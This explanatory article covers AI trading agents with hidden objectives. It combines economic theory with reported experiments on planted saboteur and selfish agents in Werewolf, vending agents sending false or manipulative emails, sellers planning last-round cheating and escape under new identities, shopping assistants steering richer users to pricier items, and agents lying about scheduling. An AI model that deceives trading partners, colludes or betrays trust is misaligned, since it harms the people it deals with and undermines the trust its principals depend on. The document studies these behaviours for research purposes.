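# How Trading Partners Respond to an Agent with a Hidden Objective

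## What it means for a trading partner to have a hidden objective

People and firms have begun to hand buying, selling and bargaining to software agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such an agent's actual goal may differ from the one it states or from the one its owner gave it. The agents and people who trade or compete with it may fail to notice, exploit it, retaliate, stop dealing with it or ask for proof of good faith. Economists developed theories of each response for human traders long before language models existed, and since 2025 researchers have been running experiments relevant to them.

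Suppose a furniture maker has an agent sell its surplus desks and instructs it to maximise profit. The agent haggles competently, but it behaves as though closing a deal were worth something in itself, which nobody wrote into its instructions. When a buyer threatens to leave, it concedes more than profit alone would justify. The buyer has to decide what to offer an agent that claims to be after profit.

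The furniture maker is the agent's principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it trades. The buyer is the counterparty. Profit is the agent's stated objective, a term that covers both what an agent says it is pursuing and what its owner told it to pursue. An agent's true objective is whatever best predicts its choices, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a wish. Here it is profit plus a premium on closing, which predicts the agent's concessions better than profit alone. A misaligned trader is an agent whose true objective differs from its stated one.

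The objective an agent's owner gives it can differ from the one the agent states to its trading partners. If a seller tells its agent to get the highest price, and the agent assures buyers it only wants a fair one, the agent is loyal to the seller but misaligned from the buyer's point of view.

### Bargaining with a partner of unknown type

In economics, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game has incomplete information when some players do not know what the others stand to gain or lose. For a long time theorists could do little with such games because each player's beliefs about the others led to further beliefs without end. A buyer's offer, for example, depends on what she thinks the seller wants, on what she thinks the seller thinks she wants, and so on.

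*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) treats each player as a random draw from a population of several types, where a type is a bundle of private characteristics. Each player knows its own type and the proportions in the population, but not the other players' types. Harsanyi's example was a pair of firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial reserves. For a trading partner with a hidden objective, the relevant characteristic is the objective.

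Suppose four in five sellers' agents always describe their goods truthfully and the rest lie whenever lying is profitable. A successful lie costs the buyer $100 and earns the liar $30. An inspection costs the buyer $5, prevents the loss, and costs a liar $60 if it exposes a lie. If all the agents willing to lie did so, skipping the inspection would cost the buyer $20 on average, so inspecting is her best response, meaning the action that best serves her objective given what she expects others to do. But if she always inspects, lying becomes unprofitable and the agents stop lying, which leaves her no reason to inspect.

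The market settles only at a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. Here the lying type lies in a quarter of its deals, which lowers the buyer's expected loss to $5, the price of an inspection. The buyer inspects a third of the time, so the liar's expected gain from lying and expected penalty are both $20. Although only one deal in twenty contains a lie, the buyer is an average of $5 worse off per deal than she would be if the lying type did not exist.

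When the players are AI agents, the weak point is the assumption that everybody knows the proportions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists "counterparty opacity" among the risks of open networks, meaning that an agent cannot establish in advance who its counterparty is, what the counterparty can do or what it intends, and no authority vouches for the counterparty.

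### Four things that look like a hidden objective

A bad deal is poor evidence of a hidden objective, because at least four other things produce bad deals.

The most familiar case is private knowledge of quality. Suppose one of the desks has a cracked joint, and the seller's agent knows it but the buyer does not. This agent is hiding a fact, but it wants exactly what it says it wants. An independent inspector who told both sides everything about the desk would solve this problem, but the deal-loving agent would still concede too much. Harsanyi showed that ignorance of another player's resources, or of their quality, and ignorance of its preferences can both be written mathematically as ignorance of its payoffs. A buyer who only has to set a price may not need to distinguish a hidden fact from a hidden objective, but a buyer choosing a remedy does, because an inspection only reveals the hidden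 fact.

Estate agents are a well-documented human case of unseen effort. In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2005) compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves. The data covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. Controlling for house characteristics, they found that agents' own houses sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. The likely reason, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, is that the selling agent keeps only 1.5% of the price. An extra $10,000 for the client earns the agent $150, and the agent has to put in the additional days of work.

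The test here is to change the agent's pay and see whether the agent's conduct changes too. Selling one's own house is the extreme version of that change. The estate agent is still a borderline case, because "my commission, less my time" predicts the agent's choices better than "the best price for my client", which makes the agent a misaligned trader by the definition above. However, the client could have worked out the estate agent's motive from the contract, and only the agent's effort was hidden. A language model earns no commission, and its owner has no contract that would reveal its leanings.

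Incompetence shows up under repetition. Run the same negotiation many times, and a merely bad negotiator sells too cheaply on one run and holds out too long on the next, while the deal-lover errs the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement:

error = bias² + variance

One study divided AI models' errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Its measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error due to variance. It is 0 when a model always errs the same way and 1 when its errors follow no pattern. The study tested fixed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance became. None of the tasks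 was a market, but if the result carries over, failures in long negotiations should look more like inconsistent mistakes than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

Bias does not settle the matter either. An agent that misreads the same discount table every time will err consistently without preferring anything.

That last agent is making an honest error, which can be confirmed by correcting it. Its offers change once it sees the right table, while a misaligned trader is likely to reach the old result by another route. In practice, identifying an honest error takes care, especially when an agent's errors always favour it. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which rival language models run vending businesses for a year. They checked factual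 claims in the emails against the simulator's records, but excluded same-day claims about cash from the count of falsehoods because balances drift during the day and too many honest statements would have looked like lies.

### Who bears the cost, and how they can respond

The possible responses to a misaligned trader are these:

- No notice: the counterparty carries on as if the stated objective were the true one.
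- Exploitation: it gains at the trader's expense by using what it knows or suspects about the trader's objective.
- Retaliation: it makes the trader worse off for what it did, at some short-run cost to itself.
- Refusal: it stops dealing with the trader, or with everyone it cannot tell apart from the trader.
- Signalling: a trader in good faith takes an action that would cost a misaligned one more, which mere assurances (cheap talk) do not.
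- Screening: the counterparty offers terms that different types will accept or refuse, so that the choice gives the type away.

Which of these to expect depends largely on who loses money from the misalignment. The seller that favors closing deals costs its own principal money, and the buyer keeps the difference. A buyer who notices has good reason to exploit the habit and no reason to report it. The furniture maker has a reason to act, but it sees a long list of completed sales, which looks like good performance.

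When the counterparty bears the loss from a hidden objective, as with a false description of the goods, it becomes worthwhile to retaliate, refuse to trade or screen agents. An agent can defeat these responses by choosing when to defect. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest, when refusing to trade with it again recovers nothing.

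A rival firm is in a different position because it has no deal to refuse. If a competitor's agent sells below cost to drive the rival out, the rival can match the price, leave the market or complain to a regulator. Customers are unlikely to help, since they benefit from the low prices for now. In price-fixing, by contrast, a rival that receives the proposal may profit from joining in, while customers pay higher prices.

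A saboteur harms everyone, and offering it better terms will not stop it, because it wants others to lose. Its partners can only exclude it, and they have to find it first. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, tested this outside any market, in the party game Werewolf, where six villagers try to vote out two hidden werewolves. When every player was loyal to its side, the village won about 71% of games. When the researchers secretly turned the Seer, a villager who can look up other players' roles, against the village, its win rate fell by as much as 57%. The turned players' private reasoning changed markedly, but what they said publicly hardly changed.

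### A buyer's agent that works against its user

The deal-loving seller is invented, but researchers have measured something like it on the buyer's side. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which an AI assistant shopped for a user whose profile or inbox it could usually read. They built three fixed catalogues of 200 items each: flights from Denver to Chicago at $91 to $883, health insurance plans, and doctoral programmes in computer science. They also created 32 fictional users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five traits with two possible values, such as rich or struggling and senior or entry-level. Every user made the same requests. Prices never changed, so the assistant could affect the result only through the five items it recommended, and the researchers recorded their average price.

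Eight of the 13 models, which came from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3.5 families, recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain with usable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall between rich and poor users, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. The gaps for GPT-5.5 were $92 and $122. Assistants with personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users than an assistant that knew nothing about the user.

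A rich traveller may well prefer business class, so a gap between rich and poor users on "find me a flight" does not show that the assistant is working against anyone. The request for the cheapest flight is a better test. On that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, while the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. The paper's discussion describes Gemini's $208 as the excess over the cheapest option, but it is the difference between the averages for rich and poor users. The assistants seldom mentioned any trade-off. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

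This behavior could reflect a hidden objective or something that only resembles one. Random incompetence doesn't explain it, because the recommendations track the user's wealth. When the researchers blocked the user's financial details, every model's flight gap fell to $17 or less. When they blocked employment details instead, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171. Misreading is harder to rule out. The researchers suspect that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheapest relative to what the user can comfortably afford. That would be an example of what Reid and colleagues call the specification-execution gap, the difference between what a principal meant and how the agent interpreted it. Priyanshu and colleagues assume neither intentions nor a utility function.

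A small gap can also mislead. The smallest Qwen model showed almost no gap, but it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano's result is better evidence of good conduct because it looked them up in 87% of trials and barely acted on them. The study has no sellers who could react. An airline that learned of such an assistant would have little reason to complain, since it would gain from every rich traveller who used it.

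### Three grades of evidence

Researchers can come to know a trader's true objective in three ways, and these differ in how much they prove.

Researchers can plant a hidden objective by writing it into one agent's instructions. Fauchard and colleagues did this in the game Werewolf and could check that the instruction took hold. With the Qwen model, the village Doctor, who can protect one player a night, protected itself 5.7% of the time when loyal and 38% of the time when told to care only about its own survival. Planting the objective is the most reliable way to study responses, since the experimenter knows what there was to notice. But it is somewhat artificial, because an order in a prompt may be cruder than a tendency a model picked up in training, and Werewolf players expect treachery from the start.

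Researchers can induce a hidden objective by making deceit profitable, without instructing the agent to deceive. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model sellers worked under a reputation system while researchers probed their plans. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, and about 63% showed signs of planning to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. These figures measure plans, so they don't show how many sellers actually cheated. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes the same pattern in its survey of earlier experiments, where agents behaved worse once honesty conflicted with payoff. Such an agent may be faithfully pursuing the profit its owner wants, in which case its objective is hidden only from its trading partner.

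Researchers can also infer a hidden objective from an agent's conduct. Li and colleagues told their vending agents to run a profitable business and gave them no guidance on honesty. Of the agents' 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The personal-assistant study also provides evidence from conduct. This kind of evidence comes closest to ordinary use, but several objectives can fit the same behaviour. An agent may send a false email to increase profit, to retaliate for an earlier lie, or because it is copying a habit from its training data. Li and colleagues had a second model read the senders' written reasoning for signs of intent, which helps to the extent that this reasoning accurately records why the agents acted.

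*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which agents buy and sell for individual users, and it nearly covers all three grades of hidden objective in one setting. Its 45 runs test five models under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure and adversarial instructions, which roughly correspond to inferred, induced and planted objectives.

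## Whether an objective that nobody can see changes what rivals do

The furniture maker's deal-loving agent cost its owner money. The same habit can earn the owner money against a rival firm, but only if the rival knows about or at least suspects it. Economists worked out why for human managers in the 1980s, then argued about whether the result holds when nobody outside the firm can see the manager's objective.

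### One market, with and without the secret

Two firms make the same product. Each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's choice, and the market price is then $100 minus their total output. A unit costs $10 to make. Economists call this Cournot competition. If firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1 earns most by producing

q₁ = (90 − q₂) / 2

and the same formula with the firms swapped gives firm 2's best response. Both formulas hold at once only when each firm produces 30, which is the Nash equilibrium. The price is $40 and each firm earns $900.

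Now suppose an agent runs firm 1. Its stated objective is profit, but it also values each unit sold at $22.50. Firm 2 suspects nothing and produces 30 as before. The agent produces 41.25, and the price drops to $28.75. Firm 1's owner earns about $773 and firm 2 earns $562.50, both less than before, while customers benefit from the lower price.

If firm 2 knows the agent's objective, it expects the extra output and cuts its own. Firm 1's agent can then produce more, and outputs settle at 45 for firm 1 and 22.5 for firm 2. Firm 1's owner earns $1,012.50, more than an ordinary profit-maximising agent would have earned it, and firm 2 earns $506.25. Firm 2 cuts back because, in a one-off encounter, producing any more would lower its own profit.

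The owner gains only if firm 2 cuts back. As long as the objective stays hidden, firm 2 stays at 30, and the owner can do no better against 30 than with an objective of plain profit.

### Owners who bend their agents' goals on purpose

If a volume-seeking agent can pay, an owner might want to create one. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, studied managers with just this kind of objective, profit plus a bonus on output. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, used sales revenue instead. Their managers maximise

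α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

and the owner picks α. At α = 1 the manager cares only about profit, and below 1 he ignores part of the cost of production. In the market above, an owner facing a plain profit-maximiser does best with α = −1.25, which works out to the same thing as a bonus of $22.50 a unit. The example's agent therefore has exactly the objective that a calculating owner would have given it. A negative weight on profit looks absurd, but Fershtman and Judd note that owners may indeed penalise profit if costs are low enough.

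Firm 2's owner can offer the same kind of bonus. When both owners do, each chooses $18 a unit, and each firm produces 36 units and earns $648 instead of $900. An owner who went back to plain profit while the other kept the bonus would earn only $576, so neither wants to stop first. Owners have this incentive only in markets with a few firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd show that α approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

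Their result depends on several premises. The owners set the contracts first and leave them in force. Each manager knows the rival manager's contract when choosing output. Owners can base pay only on a linear mix of profit and sales, and they write the contracts before they know what demand or costs will be. This last premise is important because an owner who knew demand and costs in advance could order a specific quantity, and a rival couldn't get an agent with orders to make exactly 30 units to change its output. Against such an agent, a bonus that everyone knows about would earn firm 1 the same $773 as a secret one.

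Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They defend this by arguing that firms seldom change the contracts, that managers would learn them through repeated dealings, and that each owner wants its own contract known. They concede that an owner would gain nothing by distorting its manager's incentives if the rival's manager did not react.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that if everybody knows the contracts, and knows that everybody knows them, any outcome that cannot be improved for one owner without hurting the other can become the game's only equilibrium. In the example, this includes the perfect cartel outcome, where each firm produces 22.5 units and earns $1,012.50.

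### Katz's objection

Suppose firm 1's owner announces the $22.50 bonus, and firm 2 believes it and cuts its output to 22.5 units. The owner can now do better by secretly cancelling the bonus. Firm 1 would then maximise profit by producing 33.75 units, earning about $1,139 instead of the $1,012.50 it would earn with the bonus in force. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the non-binding announcement, and both firms go back to producing 30 units.

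Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, made the general point that secret contracts cannot commit anyone in a way that changes Nash equilibrium outcomes, provided everyone knows that two conditions hold. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the owner and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, secret delegation does not change the predicted outcome in a game with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the output example.

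Katz also thought that these conditions typically fail. For example, a firm that cannot watch its sales staff might pay them commission to keep them working. Commission makes them push sales volume, and the firm would lose their effort if it cancelled the scheme. A rival that has never seen the contract can still expect them to keep pushing volume. In such cases, a contract written for purely internal reasons also commits the agent.

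A language-model agent that accidentally favors volume is more like the commissioned sales staff than like the owner with a secret bonus. Its owner never chose that objective and may be unable to remove it, so there may be nothing to cancel secretly. This answers only half of Katz's objection, because firm 2 still needs a reason to think that this particular agent favors volume.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another way that a hidden contract can change what a rival does. They studied games in which players take turns and can see whether they face an agent, but not the terms of its contract. In their example, player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and player 2 $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Without an agent, player 2 would accept the $1, so player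 1 would make the low offer. But she can hire an agent on a tough contract, which rewards it for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, or on a weak contract, which rewards it for accepting any offer.

Player 1 should offer high only if he thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to be tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should think so, because the other player's decision to hire an agent reveals that the contract makes the agent tough. She would not pay for an agent who gets her only the $1 she could have had for free. The argument holds as long as the agent costs less than $4 in total.

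The inference depends on the assumption that player 2 has no other reason to hire. If a firm uses an AI agent to save staff time, rivals can infer little about the agent's instructions from its presence. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise found that secret delegation can help only in some circumstances. Whether it does depends on whether the owner sets the agent's incentives or dictates its moves, whether the game can repeat, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement.

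### A rival that only suspects

Real rivals are rarely certain either way. Suppose firm 2 thinks there is a probability m that firm 1's agent is the volume-seeking type and otherwise takes it for an ordinary profit-maximiser. It responds to the average of what the two types would produce, and its output becomes

q₂ = 30 − 7.5m

At m = 0.2, a rival that believes the firm has the defect produces 28.5 units. If the firm is actually an ordinary profit-maximiser, it produces 30.75 units and earns about $946, which is $46 more than it would earn if the rival knew it had no defect. The table gives both firms' outputs and profits for each combination of what the rival believes and what is true.

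| What firm 2 believes | What firm 1's agent is | Output, firm 1 / firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 / firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 30 / 30 | $900 / $900 |
| Ordinary | Volume-seeking | 41.25 / 30 | $773 / $563 |
| 20% chance of volume-seeking | Ordinary | 30.75 / 28.5 | $946 / $876 |
| 20% chance of volume-seeking | Volume-seeking | 42 / 28.5 | $819 / $556 |
| Volume-seeking | Volume-seeking | 45 / 22.5 | $1,013 / $506 |
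| Volume-seeking | Ordinary | 33.75 / 22.5 | $1,139 / $759 |

When firm 2 is only slightly suspicious (m = 0.2), the owner of a real volume-seeker earns $819, and earns more than $900 only once m passes about 54%. Whatever firm 2 believes, an ordinary agent earns its owner more than a volume-seeking one, because both face the same output from firm 2. The owner does best with an ordinary agent that firm 2 believes is a volume-seeker. Ordinary firms therefore have a motive to encourage that belief, and firm 2 has a motive to check it against the agent's conduct.

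### When firms compete on price

All of this reverses if the firms set prices instead of quantities, because a firm usually charges less when it expects its rival to do the same, whereas it produces less when it expects its rival to produce more.

Suppose the two products differ a little, so that the cheaper firm does not take every customer. Each firm sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and a unit still costs $10. Two profit-maximisers charge $40 and earn $1,800 each. If firm 1's agent secretly has the same $22.50 taste for volume, it charges $28.75 and its owner earns $1,547. If firm 2 finds out, it cuts its price from $40 to $37, firm 1's price falls to $28, and the owner earns only $1,458. Exposure therefore lowers the owner's profit here, although it raised it in the output market.

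The profitable distortion is now a reluctance to sell. If the agent treats every sale as if it cost an extra $3.75, and firm 2 knows this, firm 1's price rises to $42 and firm 2's to $40.50. Firm 1 then earns $1,808 and firm 2 earns $1,860.50. Both owners gain at customers' expense, firm 2's more than firm 1's. If firm 2 didn't know about the reluctance, firm 1's owner would earn $1,793, slightly less than with an ordinary agent, so Katz's objection applies to prices as well.

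Fershtman and Judd prove more generally that under price competition with linear demand, owners choose α above 1. Sklivas also found, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), that delegation moves firms that choose quantities towards perfect competition and firms that choose prices towards collusion. An agent that runs a shop usually sets prices, so a known preference for sales volume is more likely to hurt its owner than to help.

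### Which objectives last when others can see them

An objective can also spread without anybody choosing it. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Each member acts on its own preferences, which can be anything, but material payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

When players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In the output market, that means each firm produces 30 units, as if everyone maximised profit. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the pair more on average. For the two firms, that is the cartel outcome of 22.5 units each. An inefficient outcome is unstable in this case because newcomers who recognise one another can cooperate among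 themselves and treat everyone else as before. They do as well against incumbents as incumbents do, and better against each other.

The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model can also give their agents visible objectives, yet each firm still produces 36 units. The owners can offer only a fixed mix of profit and sales, and an agent on that contract cannot produce less just when it faces partners like itself.

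Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even a very small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on players seeing those preferences in full. If they instead receive an almost uninformative signal of each other's preferences, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching) stays stable, however often the signal arrives. A rare leak of everything an agent wants could therefore matter more than frequent vague hints in its emails.

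### Choosing the preferences of an AI agent

It is hard to hire a manager who sincerely dislikes profit, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI removes much of this limit, because designers can in principle choose an agent's preferences quite flexibly. They suggest studying a "preference selection game", in which people first choose what their agents will want and the agents then bargain with each other. A person often does best with an agent that is less eager for a deal than they are. Hadfield and Koh warn that if both sides reason this way, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. The two owners who earn $648 instead of $900 are a mild example. In a more extreme case, two agents that each refuse anything under 60% of the gains would never trade.

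The choice of objective can influence rivals only if they can tell what the objective is. Hadfield and Koh point out that machine learning leaves an agent's goals opaque, and they cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. But software agents might be able to read each other's source code and make their own play depend on it, which human managers cannot do. That would help most with simple programs. If firm 1's agent acquired its preference for volume in training, a rival could read all the instructions given to the agent without finding the $22.50.

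A firm may find it easier to convince rivals that it changes prices slowly than that it has an unusual objective, because rivals can time its price changes without access to its algorithm. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats the settings that govern how a pricing algorithm adapts as the firm's strategic choice and analyses the equilibrium between firms that choose them. It also cites earlier work in which a firm profits by adopting slower pricing technology.

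### Whether to tell one's own agent the truth

An owner may also give its agent a false objective to correct an agent that already pursues the wrong goal, whether or not any rival reacts. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use learning agents to play a repeated game for them. The agents minimise regret, meaning the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. Users generally had an incentive to misreport their parameters, such as an item's value to them, to their own agents.

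Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when honesty towards one's own agent is the best policy. The agent turns whatever its principal reports into an action, such as a bid. Some actions are within reach, in the sense that some report would produce them, and others are not. Dube's theorem is an equality:

largest gain from misreporting = payoff of the best action within reach − payoff of the action that honesty produces

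The right-hand side is the agent's "within-range regret". Honesty is optimal exactly when this regret is zero, and Dube then calls the agent loyal over that range. The proof is short, because a principal can reach an action only by making some report, and the best misreport is the one that leads to the best reachable action. The theorem is close to a definition, and Dube claims only that it generalises the earlier auction results. It adds a quantity that one can estimate by sampling the agent's behaviour.

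When a bidding agent always bids the value its client reports, whether the client should report honestly depends on the rules of the auction. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is optimal, so the client should be honest. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest report guarantees zero profit, so the client should report a lower value.

The theorem has a consequence for safety limits on agents. Dube proves that, when the principal has a single best reachable action, no limit can do all three of the following at once:

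- make an honest report lead to something other than that action
- leave honesty the best policy
- keep that action reachable through some report

If the best bid is half of the client's value and a rule holds the agent's bid to 40% of the value the client reports, the client overstates its value by 25%, and the agent still bids half of the true value.

Dube measured this in July 2026 on 25 deployed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, against a competitor whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. The best bid in this auction is half the client's value. Dube then added a misalignment outside the model, using a program that left the first 40 of any bid unchanged and cut the rest to 40% of its size. The model had no information about this change. When a client with a value of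 200 reported it honestly, the model typically bid 100, which the program reduced to 64. For the program to submit a bid of 100, the client had to claim a value of about 380.

Clients could gain by misreporting their values to any of the 25 models. Seventeen of the models bid identically, and their clients could gain 5.79 on average by overstating their values by a factor of 1.76. That gain is about 15% of the 37.5 that a client could expect from the best possible bids. These 17 models all bid rationally, so their identical scores result from the arithmetic of the cap and can't be used to infer the models' own leanings. Some of the smaller models scored lower only because they bid less accurately.

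The limit's effect depended heavily on how Dube imposed it. When five of the models chose from a short menu of permitted bids that included the best one, four chose it, and honesty became optimal again. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high. A hard ceiling of 40 also removed the reason to lie with all 25 models, but it left the client worse off by 16.2 on average. Telling the models the formula for the cap worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly worked for Claude Sonnet 5, but the other three overcorrected and did worse than before.

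The experiment does not test how rivals respond, because the competitor was a random number and could not react. Dube leaves open whether it would be an equilibrium for all clients to inflate their reports. But the result complicates the remedy of making agents' instructions visible. A competitor that saw the instruction to bid for a client with a value of 380 would misjudge the client's value by almost a factor of two, and would predict the bid correctly only if it also knew about the cap.

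## How counterparties work out what a partner wants, and how often they fail

In the output market example, firm 2's best response depended on m, the probability that its rival's agent was the volume-seeking type. The example assumed a value for m. A real counterparty has to estimate m from what the other agent does and says, and an agent with a hidden objective has some control over both.

### Learning from deliveries

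Suppose 10% of the sellers in a marketplace are misaligned. They promise sound goods, but half of what they ship is bad. Honest sellers ship bad goods 5% of the time by accident. A buyer picks a seller at random and receives a bad delivery.

Out of 1,000 sellers, 100 are misaligned, and 50 of those would ship something bad. Of the 900 honest sellers, 45 would. So 50 of the 95 bad deliveries come from misaligned sellers, and the buyer's suspicion should rise from 10% to about 53%. If the delivery had been good, the buyer's suspicion should have fallen to about 5.5%, because 50 of the 905 good deliveries come from misaligned sellers.

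This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a misaligned seller does this ÷ chance that an honest one does)

The buyer's suspicion of the seller starts at odds of 1 to 9. A bad delivery multiplies the odds by 10 and a good one multiplies them by 0.53, so about four good deliveries offset one bad one. A buyer who accuses the seller after one bad delivery will be wrong almost half the time. A second bad delivery in a row would raise the buyer's suspicion to 92%.

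The buyer's conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 1% of sellers were misaligned, the same bad delivery would raise the buyer's estimate that this seller is misaligned to only 9%. Knowing which model a counterparty runs on may help a buyer choose the starting figure. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models in negotiation scenarios, found lie rates of about 11% for Grok-4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are a rough guide at best, since an agent that lies in a negotiation may be serving its own principal faithfully.

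### When misaligned sellers behave like honest ones

A misaligned seller can slow the buyer's learning by cheating less. If it ships bad goods half the time, the buyer needs about five deliveries on average to go from 10% to 90% sure that the seller is misaligned. If it ships bad goods 10% of the time, the buyer needs about 210. At 5%, which is also an honest seller's rate, the buyer learns nothing from the deliveries. Economists call this pooling, which means that different types take the same action, so an observer can't use it to distinguish them.

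The buyer loses nothing while a misaligned seller pools with honest ones, because the goods are just as sound. The buyer loses at the last-mile betrayal that Reid and colleagues describe. A careful buyer should therefore ask, for each past delivery, whether a misaligned seller would have wanted to cheat. A hundred good $10 deliveries are weak evidence about a $10,000 order, because a misaligned seller may have been waiting for a larger order.

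A seller that pools with honest sellers by delivering what they would deliver at least gives up the profit it could have made by cheating, but a misaligned agent gives up nothing by writing what an honest one would have written.

### One refusal, several motives

Unusual conduct can also fit more than one objective. The furniture maker's deal-loving agent concedes too much, but so might an agent whose owner needs cash by Friday, or one that overestimates the buyer's other options. If all three are equally likely to make a given concession, seeing it doesn't help the buyer tell them apart.

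*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied a case of this in a simulated workplace where four employees let their AI agents divide up tasks over Slack. The researchers planted messages that two of the agents could read, showing that their users, Alice and Carol, privately refused to work with a colleague called Bob after incidents of harassment. The two agents were told to keep such things private, and other agents kept asking them for reasons. Of 135 agents that pursued the preference, 107 made false claims about task fit or scheduling, or presented a true but secondary consideration as their real reason. The agents were loyal to their users, so their objective was hidden only from the colleagues.

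In one version, the first meeting with Bob was at 4pm, and another colleague, George, had asked Alice for help at the same time. In 28 of 70 runs, Alice's agent explicitly cited the clash as a reason for refusing to join Bob. To Bob, this looked like an ordinary scheduling problem. When the researchers removed the private preference, Alice's agent asked George to reschedule or declined the time he proposed in 58 of 62 runs, and Alice ended up working with Bob in all 62.

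Bob can offer another time, though he cannot rerun the morning with a different Alice. When he did, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the scheduling argument and called the refusal a hard constraint. Claude Opus 5 sometimes said the 4pm commitment could not move, later admitted that it could, and still refused. Bob's offer removes the stated reason and shows whether the partner still refuses, which is the same test that separates an honest error from a hidden objective. This is much faster than waiting for more refusals, but it rules out only one motive at a time.

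### A hidden objective in Werewolf

The Werewolf experiment tests more directly whether others notice a planted objective. Fauchard and colleagues used four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. In each game with a misaligned player, exactly one player had a new objective, either to survive regardless of who won or to make its own team lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective, and made sure the misaligned player survived the first night so it could talk and vote.

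A saboteur on the village's side significantly lowered the village's win rate in all 12 combinations of model and role. Saboteurs did the most damage as the Seer, whose secret knowledge of other players' roles makes its lies credible. Players who cared only about surviving lowered the village's win rate by about 14 points on average, but of the 12 combinations, only the Doctor played by Qwen showed a statistically significant drop. With 30 games per setting, a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance. The selfish players also did not survive significantly more often than loyal ones.

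To see whether the new objectives left traces, the researchers turned each player's private reasoning into numerical vectors and had an algorithm sort them into three groups. The groups largely matched the three objectives. The main exception was that selfish and loyal werewolves were hard to tell apart, because both needed the village to lose. In the same analysis of players' public statements, the objectives overlapped heavily. How often players spoke showed no consistent pattern either. Saboteurs voted very differently from loyal players, but the votes were secret, and the number of votes against saboteurs hardly changed.

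A Seer's public statements gave a little evidence of its objective. A loyal Seer revealed its role or findings in about 53% of its statements, compared with 37% for a selfish Seer and 45% for a saboteur. The researchers counted these statements by searching for set phrases, and they warn against treating the results as exact rates. If the rates are taken at face value, a selfish Seer is about 1.3 times as likely as a loyal one to make a statement that reveals nothing. In the earlier example, a misaligned seller was ten times as likely as an aligned one to make a bad delivery. An observer who starts with a 10% suspicion that the Seer is selfish would need to hear seven or eight unrevealing statements in a row to reach 50%. All the players together get only eight turns to speak per day, and the observer does not know for certain who the Seer is.

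The researchers then told the players twice a day that a "Rogue" might be present, described the selfish and sabotaging kinds, and asked each player to name one or answer "None". For every model, role and objective, the loyal players answered "None" more than 90% of the time. That may have been a reasonable guess, since they had little evidence and no information about how common rogues were. The experiment shows that the warning did not help, but it can't distinguish inattentive players from players who had almost no evidence.

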